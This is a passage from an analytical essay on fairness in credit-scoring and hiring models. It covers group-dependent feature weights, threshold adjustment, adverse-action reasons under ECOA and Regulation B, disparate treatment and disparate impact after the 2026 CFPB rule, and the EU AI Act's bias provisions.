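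Germino and colleagues also draw on John Thibaut and Laurens Walker (1975), who found that people will accept an unfavourable outcome if they think the process was fair. The finding is about perceptions, so it gives a lender a reason to be open about its process. But few applicants ever learn how a score weighs income against tenure, so the finding gives the lender only a weak reason to care about inconsistencies that nobody can see.

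### When the same feature means different things

The main reply to the consistency argument is that a feature can carry different information in different groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the American regulation on credit discrimination, gives an example in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* (2026). A lender who assesses applications case by case may consider an applicant's age when judging length of employment, because a young applicant may have just entered the job market.

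Suppose a lender has 100 older applicants, 50 of them with long tenure, and 100 younger ones, 20 of them with long tenure. Among the older applicants, 90% of those with long tenure would repay, compared with 60% of those with short tenure. Among the younger ones, 80% would repay whatever their tenure. A model that must treat tenure the same way for everyone learns that 87% of applicants with long tenure would repay, compared with 72% of those with short tenure. If the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 75%, it refuses the 80 younger applicants with short tenure, 64 of whom would have repaid. With a model that treats tenure differently by age, the lender approves all the younger applicants and makes the same decisions about the older ones.

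In 2018, Dwork and colleagues proposed "decoupled classifiers." A developer trains several classifiers separately for each group, then chooses one per group so that the combination does well on a joint measure of accuracy and fairness.

Someone who values consistency can accept separate criteria for each group, because the lender still holds everyone to one standard, a 75% chance of repaying, and varies only how it estimates that chance. But this defence works only if the separate criteria predict better. It doesn't apply to the lender that swaps its weights between groups, because income and tenure matter equally for repayment in both. Criteria fitted to a small group can also differ by chance, so a developer should check on new data that they improve predictions for that group before relying on them.

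### What the criteria encourage people to do

Germino and colleagues also object to the incentives that group-dependent criteria create. If a model counts debt more heavily against women and gives more weight to their education than their income, women have a reason to avoid debt while getting as much education as possible, even if that lowers their income. They call this "a difficult proposition".

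The argument is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how strongly people respond. Germino and colleagues' experiments can't measure that because they use fixed records of past cases. For the lender with swapped weights, raising income by 0.1 adds 0.05 to a score in group 0 and 0.03 in group 1. With a cut-off of 0.50, this changes the decision only for people who already score at least 0.45 in group 0 or 0.47 in group 1. They would also have to know the weights, which lenders seldom publish. The effect is therefore probably small for a single loan. It could be larger in university admissions, where applicants prepare for years and advisers study who gets in.

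Equal weights don't guarantee equal incentives either. If members of one group find it harder to get a pay rise, the same reward for higher income gives them less incentive to seek one.

### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to give applicants their reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under the CFPB's commentary, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

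Threshold adjustment makes it difficult to tell applicants why they were refused. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 for group 0 and 0.40 for group 1, and the lender refuses an applicant from group 0 who scores 0.45. A letter that cites income describes the score correctly, but it omits group membership, which also helped to decide the case, since an applicant from group 1 with the same score would get the loan. A letter that did cite the applicant's race or sex would be an admission of discrimination. If the lender randomises the cut-off, some applicants are refused by chance, and none of their features explains why others with the same score got the loan.

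The first letter still gives useful advice. The applicant could reach the cut-off by raising their income by 0.1, whatever the other group's cut-off is. An explanation of the uncorrected score is incomplete, but it identifies the features that would help.

Reweighing and constrained training avoid the mismatch, because the lender bases its decision on the retrained score and can explain that score. But the explanation may be odd, since the letter may have to name postcode if retraining has given it more weight. The commentary requires lenders to give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

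The duty to give reasons is a poor way to discover that a model treats groups inconsistently. Approved applicants receive no reasons, so two people approved on different grounds won't find out. Refused applicants learn which factors counted but not how or why. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The choice of comparison can reverse the stated reason. One method the commentary accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender with swapped weights has two equally large groups of applicants, and income and tenure both average 0.3. An applicant from either group with 0.2 on each feature gets 0.16 points from the two combined. Adding the constant of 0.10 that everyone receives gives a score of 0.26, and the lender refuses the applicant.

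| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Points from income | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Points from tenure | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Largest shortfall against the applicant's own group | Income (0.05) | Tenure (0.05) |
| Largest shortfall against all applicants | Tenure (0.06) | Income (0.06) |

When compared with everyone, the applicant in group 0 receives "tenure" as the reason, although a higher income would help them more. Each letter would comply with the commentary's method, but two people with identical finances would receive different reasons, and each would get the one less useful to them.

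### Decisions as the source of harm

A critic can accept everything above and still hold that decisions harm people, not the reasoning behind them. Being refused a loan harms an applicant, but two approved applicants lose nothing if one was approved for income and the other for tenure. If past discrimination has left one group with lower recorded incomes, equalising the decisions may require treating the groups differently. The critic would prefer that to a consistent formula that keeps refusing the same people.

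Germino and colleagues partly agree. They expect a fair model to treat groups somewhat differently to correct for social bias, and they aim for the smallest difference in treatment that achieves fair results. Their training method penalizes unequal approval rates because a model can treat everyone alike and still reproduce the bias in its data.

Even someone who cares only about decisions should object to the swapped weights, because some applicants would get a different decision if they were in the other group. An auditor could discover this without attributions by switching the group label and comparing the decisions. Attributions become useful when conditions change. Suppose a recession lowers everyone's income by 0.1. Scores then fall by 0.05 in group 0 and by 0.03 in group 1, and approval rates that used to match diverge, with no warning for a lender that had monitored only those rates.

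### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact arises when a neutral policy has a disproportionate effect on a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case. In 2015 it held that the Fair Housing Act also allows them, as the CFPB recounts in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that changed the agency's policy on such claims. The Court has never decided whether ECOA allows them.

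Outcome metrics such as demographic parity are closest to the legal concept of disparate impact, while comparing how a model treats similar people is closer to disparate treatment. A developer can therefore reduce one legal risk while increasing the other. For example, lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group narrows the gap in approvals but treats applicants differently according to their group.

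The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban would also apply to an employer that ran test scores through the disparate impact remover, which gives a man and a woman different repaired scores for the same result. It is less clear whether the ban covers a score computed from a résumé, because such a score doesn't come from a test in the ordinary sense.

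Lenders face a similar barrier. Under the CFPB's commentary, a scoring system may use age, with restrictions, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". The commentary also treats relaxing credit standards for a nonminority applicant, but not for a similarly situated minority applicant, as disparate treatment. The general rule bars different treatment on a prohibited basis whichever group benefits, so a lender would struggle to defend a lower cut-off for minority applicants.

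One way lenders could once get round this was to use special purpose credit programmes, which could reserve loans for people who shared a protected characteristic. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the 2026 rule stops creditors from using race, colour, national origin or sex for this purpose in programmes that for-profit organisations offer or take part in.

Many lenders also lack the necessary data. Outside mortgages and some business loans, Regulation B generally prevents them from asking about race or sex except to test their own compliance.

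These rules push developers away from threshold adjustment, which leaves the score's reasoning intact, and towards methods that use the group in training but don't give it to the finished model as an input. Such methods can make the model rely on proxies for the group, as in the hiring example, where a constraint led the model to reward long hair.

Even that route is now less secure for lenders. Since July 2026, the commentary has treated neutral criteria as discriminatory if they act as proxies and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. A developer who adds a parity constraint to raise one group's approval rate, knowing the model will use proxies to do it, could arguably fit that description. This is an inference from the wording, and the commentary gives no example involving a training method.

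### American enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate that liability "to the maximum degree possible". For credit, the CFPB issued a final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, in which it removed the "effects test" that had been part of Regulation B since 1977 and declared that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

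The legal dispute is about how much weight to give the Act's legislative history. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. It acknowledges that a 1976 Senate report supports the opposite view by stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, titled its account of the rule *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

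The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders must follow it for now. The court's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. Mortgage lenders must still consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands.

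In employment, the statute has not changed, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its field offices in September 2025 to close every disparate-impact investigation by the end of that month. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.

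That opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. An employer that relies on that rule would then still face legal risk, without official guidance to support its approach.

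Now that Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, lenders have less legal reason to equalise approval rates. Disparate treatment is still banned, so ECOA, as the CFPB reads it, is now more about how lenders treat individual applicants.

### Whether differing attributions break the law

Popoola and Sheppard write that hidden procedural bias "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA", and they cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for this. For example, they consider it illegal for a lender to evaluate men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, even if approval rates are balanced.

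The CFPB's commentary supports them on that example. Its general rule covers the criteria lenders use to evaluate creditworthiness, and different treatment on a prohibited basis is illegal even if nobody consciously intended to discriminate. The commentary does not list equal approval rates as a defence. A scoring model with one set of weights for men and another for women would also use sex as a variable, which the commentary forbids.

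Age is an exception where the law does not demand identical criteria. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, each with the attributes that best predict repayment in that age range. The main restriction is that the system must not count age against applicants aged 62 or older. These scorecards are close to decoupled classifiers, and attributions would differ between them by design.

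The claim is weaker for models that do not receive the group label. Suppose a network has unintentionally been trained to weigh income differently by postcode. Postcode is neutral on its face, and the current commentary covers neutral criteria only if somebody intentionally designed or applied them as proxies. One could answer that unintended disparate treatment is also illegal, but the lender would reply that it applied the same function to everyone. The case is harder if the lender discovers the pattern in an audit and keeps using the model. The commentary leaves open whether that counts as intentionally applying a proxy.

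Different attributions are also not the same as different criteria. The commentary's four examples of disparate treatment involve the information a lender offers, the documents it demands and the standards it relaxes, not how much each feature contributes to a score. A pair of applicants judged by the same formula can have a high CEC score because they were imperfectly matched, and a court would have no reason to call that different treatment. According to the commentary, scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment".

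Ferrara makes a similar leap by defining equal treatment as the formal absence of disparate treatment and then requiring that a model's logic not depend on the group "either directly or indirectly". This is coherent as a technical standard but much stricter than Regulation B. A lender that applied the same income-based formula to everyone would fail Ferrara's standard if one group earned more.

Differing attributions are therefore better seen as possible evidence of disparate treatment than as disparate treatment itself. The evidence would be strongest if the applicants had the same relevant features, the difference also appeared with another attribution method, and an auditor could trace it to the group label or a deliberately chosen proxy. Even then, the lender could offer a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason.

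### European rules on bias

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article sets no maximum gap between groups and does not require a model to weigh features consistently.

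These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus amendments are now in force and have moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the category that includes credit scoring and recruitment.

The amendments also make it easier to obtain the data that most fairness interventions need. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity or religion. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process this information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper notes that they may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing, points out that Article 4a permits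 this processing but does not require providers to look for bias. For high-risk systems, that obligation still comes from Article 10.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As with the American letters, a lender could explain every decision accurately without comparing its explanations across groups.
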